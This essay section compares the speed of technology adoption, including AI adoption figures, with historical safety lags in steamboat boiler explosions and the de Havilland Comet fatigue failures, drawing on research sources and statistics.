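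The group measured the size of each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years on a trend the researchers considered clear enough to trust. They found at least one such jump in 12 of the 38 trends.

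The researchers chose those trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency of jumps they found as a rough upper limit for more typical trends. Even so, only 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps. Some famous breakthroughs did not qualify. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and the best chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

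*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, several of which changed very little for most people. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship weight. Its owners apparently never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, cut the time to send a short message from over a week to hours, but it worked for only about a month, and a replacement took eight more years. The first cable was also so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

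The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was around four times faster than the best liner. According to Grace, the record for ocean crossings jumped because aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could fly far enough to make the trip. Most passengers still crossed by ship until the 1950s.

A performance record shows what one machine can do, often at great expense, and people may not use anything like it for decades. Conversely, the oxygen furnaces and the hybrid seed spread quickly but are not among the ten great jumps. A jump in performance can still create a hazard before there are many users, as nuclear weapons did. For most machines, though, the number of people exposed to a hazard depends on use, which has usually followed a curve rather than a jump.

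### Motors in the factory and diesels on the railway

The switch from steam engines to electric motors in factories is the standard example of a slow change. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, and often built several floors to keep the shafts short. Many early buyers of electricity put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so the factory's layout stayed the same.

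Electricity did not show up in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Paul David studied this delay in 1990, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summarise his findings in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factory owners had reason to hesitate, because the gain was small at first. The large gain came when they laid out whole factories around the flow of production, which motors on individual machines made possible. This required new buildings, new ways to control the work, more freedom for workers to make decisions, and different hiring and training. Firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

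Diesel locomotives look like the opposite case. Stokey reports that they made up about 10 percent of American locomotives in 1945, almost 90 percent in 1955 and well over 95 percent in 1960. The takeover time was therefore about ten years, close to that of the oxygen furnaces.

The railways did have to replace coal and water supplies along the line with fuel tanks, and workshops full of boilermakers with people who could repair electrical equipment. But a diesel ran on the same track, pulled the same wagons and could share a line with steam engines during the change, so a railway could buy ten diesels and save money on those ten. The change was quick in the sense that some railways switched before their old machines wore out, scrapping steam engines they had bought in the 1940s.

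The switch to diesel looks much slower if one starts the count earlier. American railways first used a diesel in 1925, and diesel's share was still only 10 percent twenty years later. The contrast with the factories' switch from steam to electric motors is still useful. Neither change involved much of a network effect, since a factory with motors could sell to one with steam. They differed in how much else the owner had to alter before the new machine became profitable.

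### Will AI spread slowly?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, thinks big transitions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades. They distinguish methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them, and from adoption, when people and firms use those applications. Methods can improve in months, but adoption moves only as fast as people change their habits and organisations change how they work.

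Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But most people used generative AI rarely, and it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Computers were also expensive, while a chatbot can be free. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI may have spread more slowly than computers did if adoption is measured in hours of use.

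They also argue that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these programs used statistical methods that were decades old, and none used modern ones such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. Simple models are easier to check, which regulators often require. If this is right, it counts against the claim that technologies are always adopted before they are understood.

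The slow uptake of complex models limits how many such failures occur, but one of their examples shows that it does not prevent them all. The medical software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had used a diagnosis that someone else had made. Hospitals were using the tool before anyone outside the company understood this.

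The comparison with factory motors fits best when a firm must reorganise before AI is worth having. An AI agent that works through the same email, documents and programs as an office worker may need far less rebuilding, much as diesel locomotives could run on existing track. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each organisation has to learn by trial what an agent can safely do. Both views seem plausible for different kinds of work, since translating a manual with AI needs little reorganisation, while running a hospital ward with it would need a lot.

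Slow average adoption is also less reassuring about hazards than about jobs, because a few early adopters can cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Only a small group of specialist firms traded this way. New curbs on trading followed the crash.

### How many people and firms use AI?

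Microsoft (2026) publishes the widest comparison of countries. It estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product at least once during the period, using data collected by its own software and corrected for how common that software is. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the measure covers only selected websites and apps, leaves out AI features inside other software, and gives some countries a regional average.

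Worldwide, 15.1 percent of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures. The share was above 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore. The United States, home of the largest AI companies, ranked twenty-first at 33.0 percent.

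In the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, 28.8 percent of people used AI, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South. Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and the gap did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in a little over a year. But the ratio hardly changed, with people in the North 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

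Between those two periods the ratio of users to non-users rose by about 30 percent. Under the Fisher–Pry formula, that implies a takeover time of about nineteen years and a halfway point around 2032. This is only a rough estimate. It assumes that nearly everyone will eventually use AI. It also compares a half-year with a quarter, which makes the growth look slower than it was because a longer period includes more occasional users.

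The main source on AI use by American firms is a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question used to cover AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 has covered AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

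Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts the survey up to August 2026, shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the survey, also breaks use down by industry and task. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

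The American figures differ widely according to what each source counts:

| What the source counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Firms using AI in at least one function | 18% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
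| People of working age who used a generative AI product | 33% | April–June 2026 | IT之家 |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | 50–60% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

The employee-weighted figure is the share of workers whose firm uses AI somewhere, but many of them may never use it themselves.

How fast AI is spreading therefore depends on whether one counts specialists, firms or whole economies. AI researchers can change their methods faster than any of these groups. Very large firms in the leading industries have passed the halfway mark from which the safety lag is measured, while American firms as a whole are less than halfway to that mark. A bank and a small bakery could start using the same AI product ten years apart, and by the time the bakery starts, the bank may have found many of the product's faults.

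## Why did steamboat boilers keep exploding for decades?

Before steam, the boat trip from New Orleans to the upper Mississippi valley took three to six months of hard and dangerous labour (Kelman 2013, *Forests and Other River Perils*). In shallow water the crew pushed the boat along with long poles set in the riverbed. In 1817 the steamboat *Washington* went from New Orleans to Louisville in about 25 days. On her trial run the year before, the end of a cylinder had blown off and thrown scalding water over the crew. This was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

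Steam offered much more to anyone going upriver than to a farmer whose cargo could float to market. It soon drove out the keelboats, which had earned most of their money going upstream. By the early 1820s, keelboat revenues on the Mississippi barely covered running costs, and the boats remained in use only on shallower waters. Flatboats, which drifted downstream on the current, became more common, with 1,287 reaching New Orleans in 1816 and 2,792 in 1846–47.

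Steamboats in the East ran on calmer rivers and used James Watt's type of engine, with steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi). Western boats needed enough power to fight strong currents but had to be light enough for shallow rivers, so their builders turned to high-pressure engines. The force on a piston is the steam pressure times the piston's area, so a small cylinder at high pressure can do the work of a large one at low pressure. The western engines ran at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s, according to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008). They wasted fuel, but the West had plenty of wood. They were also light, cheap and easy to repair, which suited a region with few skilled mechanics.

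### How a boiler fails

A typical western boiler was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. The fire burned under one end, and hot gases passed through two large tubes, called flues, that ran through the water. A big boat had up to seven of these boilers side by side.

The stress that tries to split such a cylinder along its length is

**stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness**

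At 150 psi, the stress in the boiler wall is 150 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 12,600 psi. Cold wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 psi, but a simple riveted seam is about half as strong, so a new boiler could take about twice its working pressure. If rust had eaten away half the wall and the engineer raised the steam to 200 psi, the stress would be 33,600 psi and the seam would fail.

Heat could do the same damage without a rise in pressure. Water carries heat away from the iron, and on a steamboat it normally stood only an inch above the flues. An uncovered flue could become red-hot and lose most of its strength. The engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so the pump stopped at every landing while the fire kept burning. Passengers crowding to one side could also tilt the boat and drain water from the higher boilers into the lower ones. Scale, a crust of minerals and mud from the river water, kept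 water off the metal, so a plate could overheat even in a full boiler.

Some boilers were weak from the start. Makers used brittle cast iron for the ends, and dealers sold poor plate with false quality stamps.

The last protection was the safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts when the pressure gets too high. It could stick, and engineers often held it down on purpose. During a race, one captain jumped on the valve and swore he would beat the other boat or blow up. But an engineer might also tie down the valve to protect his passengers from a danger he could see, because a boat that lost power in a fast current could hit rocks or another vessel. Bernhardt writes that such accidents drowned many more passengers than boilers killed.

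When a boiler split, the water inside was far above its normal boiling point, and much of it turned to steam at once. A cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 psi held about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

### What engineers knew in 1820, 1836 and 1850

In 1820 engineers knew that too much steam could burst a boiler and that low water often came before an explosion, but they disagreed about why. Some of the remedies were already in print. Marten, a British engineer who reviewed the subject in 1866, traces public attention to an 1817 parliamentary committee that followed a deadly explosion in London. The committee recommended replacing cast iron with wrought iron or copper, pressure-testing every boiler, and fitting two safety valves. France required similar precautions from 1823.

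American steamboat owners did little of this, and theories about the cause of the explosions multiplied. Some people believed that hot iron split water into oxygen and hydrogen, which then exploded. Others blamed electricity, or a sudden burst of steam when cold water entered an overheated boiler. Leveson later compared this confusion with the state of software engineering.

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. Congress asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. The first budget was about $1,500. Historians generally count this funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

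Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist, directed the work. His team built a small glass boiler so they could watch the water, and a three-foot iron one with thermometers and gauges. They also burst boilers in a quarry outside the city. A second group under the chemist Walter Johnson measured how heat changed the strength of iron and copper.

The results, which the Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, disposed of several popular beliefs:

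- Water did not break down into explosive gases inside a boiler.
- A boiler could explode under a slow rise in pressure. Western steamboat men had thought that only a sudden jump could do it.
- Spraying water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further.
- The small taps that engineers opened to check the water level were unreliable.
- The metal plugs that French law required, which were supposed to melt and release steam if the boiler overheated, could fail because pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy.

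The Institute recommended regular inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crew, and penalties for breaking the rules. Engineers who read journals learned of its findings quickly. In Britain, *On the Explosion of One of the Boilers* (Timperley, Cubitt and colleagues, 1838) already discussed the Institute's conclusion about the hydrogen theory.

The team had shown what happens when water meets hot steam, but the effect of water washing over red-hot iron remained an open question. Johnson calculated that every nine pounds of red-hot iron could turn a pound of water into steam, so a dangerous surge was possible when a tilted boat righted itself. Engineers argued about this for decades. Bakewell, in *Explosion of the Steamer Redstone* (1852), attacked the "prevailing idea" that a boiler with plenty of water could not burst. He had examined pieces of the *Moselle*, which exploded near Cincinnati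 in 1838. The lead in its boiler joints had not melted, so water must have covered, or nearly covered, the flues. Yet in 1860 a federal inspector, Benjamin Crawford, still blamed a Pittsburgh explosion mainly on water foaming over hot iron, according to Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions*. He had heated boiler plate and found that a square foot of it could boil away 54 cubic inches of water in a little over a minute. Both men could be right about their own explosions, since either excess steam or overheated iron is enough to cause one.

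By 1850 the knowledge existed, but few of the people running boilers had it. The Institute had published its report in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new study that included long extracts from the report. The *Knoxville* blew up in December 1850, on the same day that its engineer turned away a boy who had come aboard at New Orleans selling a pamphlet on explosions. The engineer said he already knew his job and didn't need anything of that kind to read.

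### Why knowing was not enough

Lock-in to old machinery explains little of the delay. Boats wore out or sank so quickly that the average one in service was only three to three and a half years old, so owners could have installed better boilers as they replaced their boats.

Owners had little reason to pay for safety. A trained engineer cost more than an untrained one, and some men took charge of engines after three months' apprenticeship. Thomas Haldeman, an engineer and captain, complained in 1830 that scarcely one in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve. Safety devices cost from tens of dollars to $150 or more, which was a lot for a struggling owner but a small part of the price of a boat. The cheapest of 46 steamboats in an 1850 census sample cost $6,000, as Atack (1999) reports in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History*. Passengers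 could see which boat was fastest but not the state of its boiler, and many urged the captain to race.

The *Moselle* disaster pushed Congress to pass its first steamboat safety law in July 1838. Estimates of the deaths range from 81 to more than 180. The Act required inspections twice a year but set no standard for boilers to meet. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Inspectors generally just looked at the boiler, and they could not tell that way whether it would hold. The Act also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

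The Act of 1852 created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service with power to order changes. Every year inspectors had to fill each passenger boat's boilers with water and pump them up to one and a half times their working pressure. Cold water stores very little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks in this test without exploding. The Act also required a locked safety valve the crew could not tamper with, an adequate water supply, stamped iron and licensed engineers. These last rules mattered because a boiler that passed the test could still explode if someone later let the water run low.

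The Act limited steam pressure, but inspectors were content if they could keep it below 170 psi, which was over the limit. The Treasury also pressed hundreds of boats to install an alarm that used the same kind of melting alloy as the French plugs. Engineers called it a humbug, and the inspectors quietly dropped it in the early 1860s.

### Was river travel getting safer before the law?

In 1966, the historian John Burke described the explosions as the failure of an unregulated industry. In his account, public outcry and the work of experts gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. The best-known death toll, from the steamboat historian Louis Hunter, is about 3,270 people killed by explosions in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The economist David Denault later used directories of lost vessels to count 2,221 deaths over roughly the same years.

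Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, objected that a death toll says little without the amount of travel. They combined Denault's records for the western rivers with estimates of the miles travelled by passengers and crew. In 1825 these came to about 50 million person-miles, and in 1860 to 2.8 billion. Multiplying their yearly rates by their mileage, and grouping the years around the two Acts, gives these figures:

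| Years | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 3 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
| 1831–38 | 8 | 92 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 11 | 111 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 6 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

(The table omits 1830, the worst year, because the printed mileage for it repeats the figure for 1828.)

Annual deaths from boiler explosions rose until 1852, even though explosions per mile fell steadily from the beginning. Langlois and colleagues describe steady improvement based on explosions per mile, but it is doubtful that the risk of death was always falling too. Deaths per mile were higher in the 1830s than in the late 1820s because boats became larger and more crowded. The average explosion killed about five people in the late 1820s and nearly twelve in the 1830s.

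A statistical method called regression estimated the effect of each law while accounting for the general trend over time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. With these factors held constant, the rate of explosions was about 65 percent lower after the 1852 Act, and the death rate about 83 percent lower. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. Rerunning the analysis as if the later law had arrived in 1848 or 1850 made its effect disappear, which is some evidence that 1852 was the turning point.

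They also extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the Act. In 1853 the actual rate of explosions was less than a quarter of the projected rate. By 1860 it was a little over half, so on this estimate the Act mostly brought forward an improvement that was already coming. The estimate may understate the Act's effect. Most of the fall before 1852 had happened by the early 1840s, and the rate then hardly moved for a decade, so a trend line through the whole period probably exaggerates how fast boats would have improved without the Act.

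Other changes also make the comparison harder to interpret. In the years just before 1852, many boats acquired a separate pump that could supply the boilers with water while the engine was stopped. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends were also becoming more common. Bernhardt points out that in Denault's own dissertation, which used much of the same data, Denault could not show that the Inspection Service had reduced deaths.

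Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. This is the weakest part of their case, because the regression doesn't measure research. They treat the 1849 patent report as a possible turning point in understanding, but explosions killed 644 people on the western rivers in the three years after it. The research probably did matter, though in good part because the 1852 Act required people to apply the findings.

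Deaths per mile is the right measure for someone deciding whether to board a boat. Between 1839 and 1852, a passenger travelling 1,000 miles had about a one in 11,000 chance of dying in a boiler explosion. A crew member who travelled 20,000 miles in a year would have faced about a one in 540 chance, not counting the extra danger of working beside the boiler. Snags, fires and collisions added to both risks. Congress, however, had to decide whether it could prevent the deaths at a reasonable cost. A falling death rate does not settle that question, and the sharp drop after 1852 suggests that Congress could have acted sooner.

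Neither measure explains the timing of the laws very well. White (2019) argues in *Blood and Steam* that both Acts came from fear of sudden, random death, not from a change in Americans' views on regulation in general. The dates fit this argument, since the *Moselle* exploded shortly before the first Act, and Crawford remembered three explosions in one week of 1852 that killed more than two hundred people.

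### Boilers on land

The 1852 Act did not cover factories, and it did not end disasters on the rivers. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons.

In 1866 businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. An insurer has to pay when a boiler bursts, so it gains by finding faults, whereas the inspectors of 1838 depended on fees from the owners they were supposed to check. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) describes almost daily reports of accidents and attributes a very large share of them to stuck valves, bungled patches and other neglect after the boiler had left its maker. By January 1888 Hartford had found 522,873 defects in 799,582 inspections, according to *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook of 1889. The handbook also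 quotes an engineer on a safer design, the water-tube boiler, which divides the water into small portions so that a break is likely to stay local.

Insurance protected only the factories that bought it, and Hartford still counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897, an average of one a day. Without the number of boilers in use, this count doesn't show whether the risk was rising or falling.

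In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The boiler had torn open along a crack where two plates overlapped. Inspectors could not see the crack, so preventing the explosion would have taken a different kind of joint rather than better inspection. Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 to write rules for building boilers.

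Other states began to write their own rules, and a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore drew up a common code, dated 1914 and published in 1915. One of its rules banned overlapping lengthwise seams on boilers more than 36 inches across. Each state that adopted the code gave manufacturers another reason to build to it.

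### The six dates

| Date | Steamboats on the western rivers |
|---|---|
| First use | 1811–12 |
| Use by half the relevant users | Early 1820s for upstream freight; flatboats kept much of the downstream trade |
| First serious harm | 1816, the *Washington* |
| Accepted explanation | 1836 among specialists, with some disputes continuing past 1860 |
| Available remedy | 1817–23, in British recommendations and French rules |
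| Remedy in general use | From 1853 on passenger boats; on land, only after 1915, as states adopted the ASME code |

It therefore took about fifteen years to explain the explosions and about thirty for a remedy to come into general use. People travelled about 20 billion person-miles on these boats between 1825 and 1852. Nearly nine tenths of that travel and more than three quarters of the deaths came after 1836, by which time the Franklin Institute had explained why the boilers exploded.

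## Why did the first jet airliner pass its tests and then break up?

An airliner's cabin is a thin metal cylinder with higher pressure inside than out. De Havilland tested the cabin of its Comet, the first jet airliner, well beyond what any country required, but one still burst in flight within two years of the plane entering service.

The Comet began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC on 2 May 1952 and was far faster than propeller airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* adds that it flew higher and more smoothly than anything the public had known, with a quieter cabin. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the main source on what went wrong, explains that jet engines could carry a paying load over a useful distance only if the aircraft was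 light and cruised above 35,000 feet, twice the usual height.

People cannot breathe properly at that height, so pumps kept the cabin at the pressure found at about 8,000 feet. The pressure inside was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. This difference pushed the cabin walls outwards, and each flight applied and released that load once.

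The skin that held the pressure was 0.036 inches thick, about the same as a credit card. The formula for boilers multiplies pressure by radius and divides by thickness, which puts the stress in the cabin sides at 8.25 × 61.5 ÷ 0.036, or about 14,000 psi, ignoring the frames that shared the load. The aluminium alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so a new Comet cabin seemed to have a larger margin than a new steamboat boiler.

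### How metal fatigue works

Metal that can hold a heavy steady load may break under a lighter one applied and removed thousands of times. Engineers had studied this problem, called metal fatigue, for a century before the Comet. Each loading can lengthen a tiny crack, and the higher the stress, the fewer loadings the metal survives. Cracks tend to start at openings, because the metal at their corners has to carry load that the missing metal would have carried. A rivet hole near a corner raises the stress further.

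In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962), Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris describe how fatigue cracks grew in a Comet cabin that they pressurised under water until it had been through 11,319 cycles. They saw the first crack at 5,248 cycles, when it was a fifth of an inch long. Cracks grew by about an inch in 500 cycles at first, and most became critical at around six and a half inches. One grew from 7.1 inches to about 12 feet in a single cycle.

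By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, that part of the skin had used up about 90 percent of its life. The researchers had stripped off the paint and knew where to look, so an airline's mechanics might have noticed the crack even later.

### What de Havilland tested, and when

British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times its working pressure, and to be strong enough to withstand twice that working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times working pressure and tested to twice working pressure. Its engineers pressurized a 26-foot front section of the cabin above working pressure about 30 times, and to just over working pressure another 2,000 times.

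The designers wanted to be sure no window or door would blow out. They also believed that a cabin which survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, agreed. Nobody ran a fatigue test on the cabin before passengers flew in it. Fatigue researchers at the time concentrated on wings, because gusts load a wing many times in each flight and had already broken the wings of some transport aircraft.

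Officials began drafting rules for repeated cabin tests in late 1952. In July 1953, more than a year after the first passenger flight, de Havilland put the same front section through about 16,000 more cycles. The test ended when the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The same kind of failure destroyed an airliner four months later. Because the company had planned for a life of 10,000 flights and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, the engineers took the test result as proof of an ample margin.

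### Two losses in three months

On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board looked for possible causes. Its members considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, wing fatigue, weak window panels and engine fires, and thought fire was the most likely cause. They ordered many modifications, including steel plate around parts of the engines, but none dealt with fatigue in the cabin skin, which the 1953 test seemed to have ruled out. The board's chairman told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

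Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, which had made only 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing 21 people. Its cabin had passed a test in February at a third above its working pressure. A cabin with a small crack can pass such a test and still fail after a few more weeks of flying.

The court later blamed nobody for the return to service, since no country normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident. But another Comet had broken up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43. An Indian court attributed that loss to the storm, and the British inquiry saw no good reason to disagree. In March 1954, however, the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, had warned that the Calcutta and Elba accidents might share a cause, while still recommending that flights resume.

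### The tank at Farnborough

The government withdrew the Comet's certificate on 12 April. Six days later Arnold Hall, the director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff took a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, enclosed its cabin in a tank and filled both with water. If the cabin had burst under air pressure, it would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water avoided that danger, as it had in the steamboat inspectors' tests.

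In tests that began in early June, pumps raised and lowered the cabin pressure while machinery bent the wings as gusts would. After 1,830 simulated flights, or about 3,060 flights counting those before the test, the cabin split open from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Strain gauges fitted later indicated a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin there. De Havilland had estimated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches, which hid the peak.

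Meanwhile the Royal Navy was recovering the Elba aircraft from water 420 to 600 feet deep. Farnborough's engineers launched wooden models designed to break apart in the air to learn how the pieces of a Comet would fall. They also reconsidered where the first fragments might have landed. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two windows for radio aerials. The metal showed fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Paint from the cabin had also marked the wings, so the wings must still have been attached when the cabin burst.

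Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. If a cabin typically lasted 3,000 flights, he thought it improbable that two would fail at around 1,000. Percy Walker of Farnborough answered that fatigue lives at such high stress vary by at least nine to one between supposedly identical structures, while these three cabins' lives differed by less than four to one. The tank test also left out engine vibration and other loads, so he thought 3,060 simulated flights might equal 2,500 in service.

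Walker's argument shows that early failures were possible, and the roof fragment is much stronger evidence that one happened. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba. The Naples wreck lay more than 3,000 feet down, and the court said only that the same cause was "at least possible" for that accident.

### How the overload misled the engineers

The front section had lasted about six times as long as the cabin at Farnborough. The main reason seems to be that de Havilland had already tested it at double the normal pressure. Doubling the 43,000 psi stress at a window corner gives 86,000 psi, well above the alloy's breaking strength. The corner did not break because a small area of metal stretched permanently and passed some of its load to the metal around it.

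When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched area. Each later cycle had to overcome this compression before it could put the corner in tension, so the peak stress was lower than in a new cabin. The FAA calls this process cold-working, and no Comet in airline service had been through it.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, told the inquiry that he had known an overload might lengthen the section's life. He had thought this did not matter because 16,000 cycles was so far above what the fleet needed. The company did not know how large the effect could be, and testing a second cabin with no history of overloads would have given it an idea.

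The court called the overload only a partial explanation. The test section also lacked some of its windows, and a stiff bulkhead sealed its open end close to the remaining windows, which may have changed the stress around them.

### Were square windows to blame?

The Comet's windows were rectangles, 16.6 inches by 14, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. The popular account says the Comet crashed because its windows were square, but the crack at Elba probably started at an aerial window in the roof, not at a passenger window.

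The shape of the windows did matter, because stress at the corners was two to three times the level elsewhere in the cabin. But Atkinson and colleagues found that every crack in their test began at a rivet hole and none at the edge of an opening, where the measured stress was highest. They estimated that a hole could triple the stress beside it. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that the Comet 2, which had rounded windows, still cracked at rivet holes in tests.

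*Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) adds that the cabin had no crack-stopper straps, metal bands that stop a crack from spreading. Improving only the window shape would have left the thin skin, the sharp-edged holes and the lack of straps. De Havilland's plan for later Comets included thicker skin as well as redesigned windows.

### How quickly did other airlines switch to jets?

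The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, about three weeks before Pan American began flying the larger Boeing 707 across the Atlantic. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* describes the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 as already dominating the market when the Comet 4 appeared. This dominance can only refer to orders, because the DC-8 carried no passengers until 1959.

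By the mid-1960s jets carried most passengers on the main long-distance routes, and airlines had sold off piston airliners that were only a few years old. Jets made journeys much shorter, which was easy to see in a timetable. An airline could also buy a few jets and profit from them whatever its rivals did, much as a railway could with diesels. However, many airports had to lengthen their runways. Propeller aircraft lasted longer on short routes, where speed saved less time.

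### From safe life to damage tolerance

The Comet's designers followed an approach called safe life, in which engineers estimate how many flights a structure can make before it cracks, allow a margin, and retire or replace it at that point. After the Comet accidents, British regulators kept this kind of calculation but demanded better evidence for it. From July 1956 they required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

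Boeing and other manufacturers turned to fail-safe design, in which the structure must survive even if one part breaks. Neighbouring parts take over the load, and straps stop or turn a crack. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) documents tests in which Douglas drove wedges into a DC-8 fuselage to check that it could stop a crack. Wanhill and colleagues credit the Comet accidents and other experience for the move to fail-safe design, and note that the first fail-safe rules did not require full-scale tests.

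A backup part protects an aircraft only if someone notices that the first part has broken. The US Air Force learned this from the loss of an F-4 fighter in 1973, according to John Lincoln, one of its engineers. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost half its tailplane to fatigue while landing, although its designers had considered the structure fail-safe.

A different weakness had appeared in 1969, when an F-111 bomber lost a wing after about 100 hours of flying. The steel had contained a flaw since it was forged. The accident led to damage-tolerant design, in which engineers assume that a new aircraft already contains cracks. They calculate how fast a crack will grow and schedule inspections to find it before it becomes dangerous. The method entered American and European civil rules in 1978, according to TU Delft's *AE1102 Structures Slides 11*.

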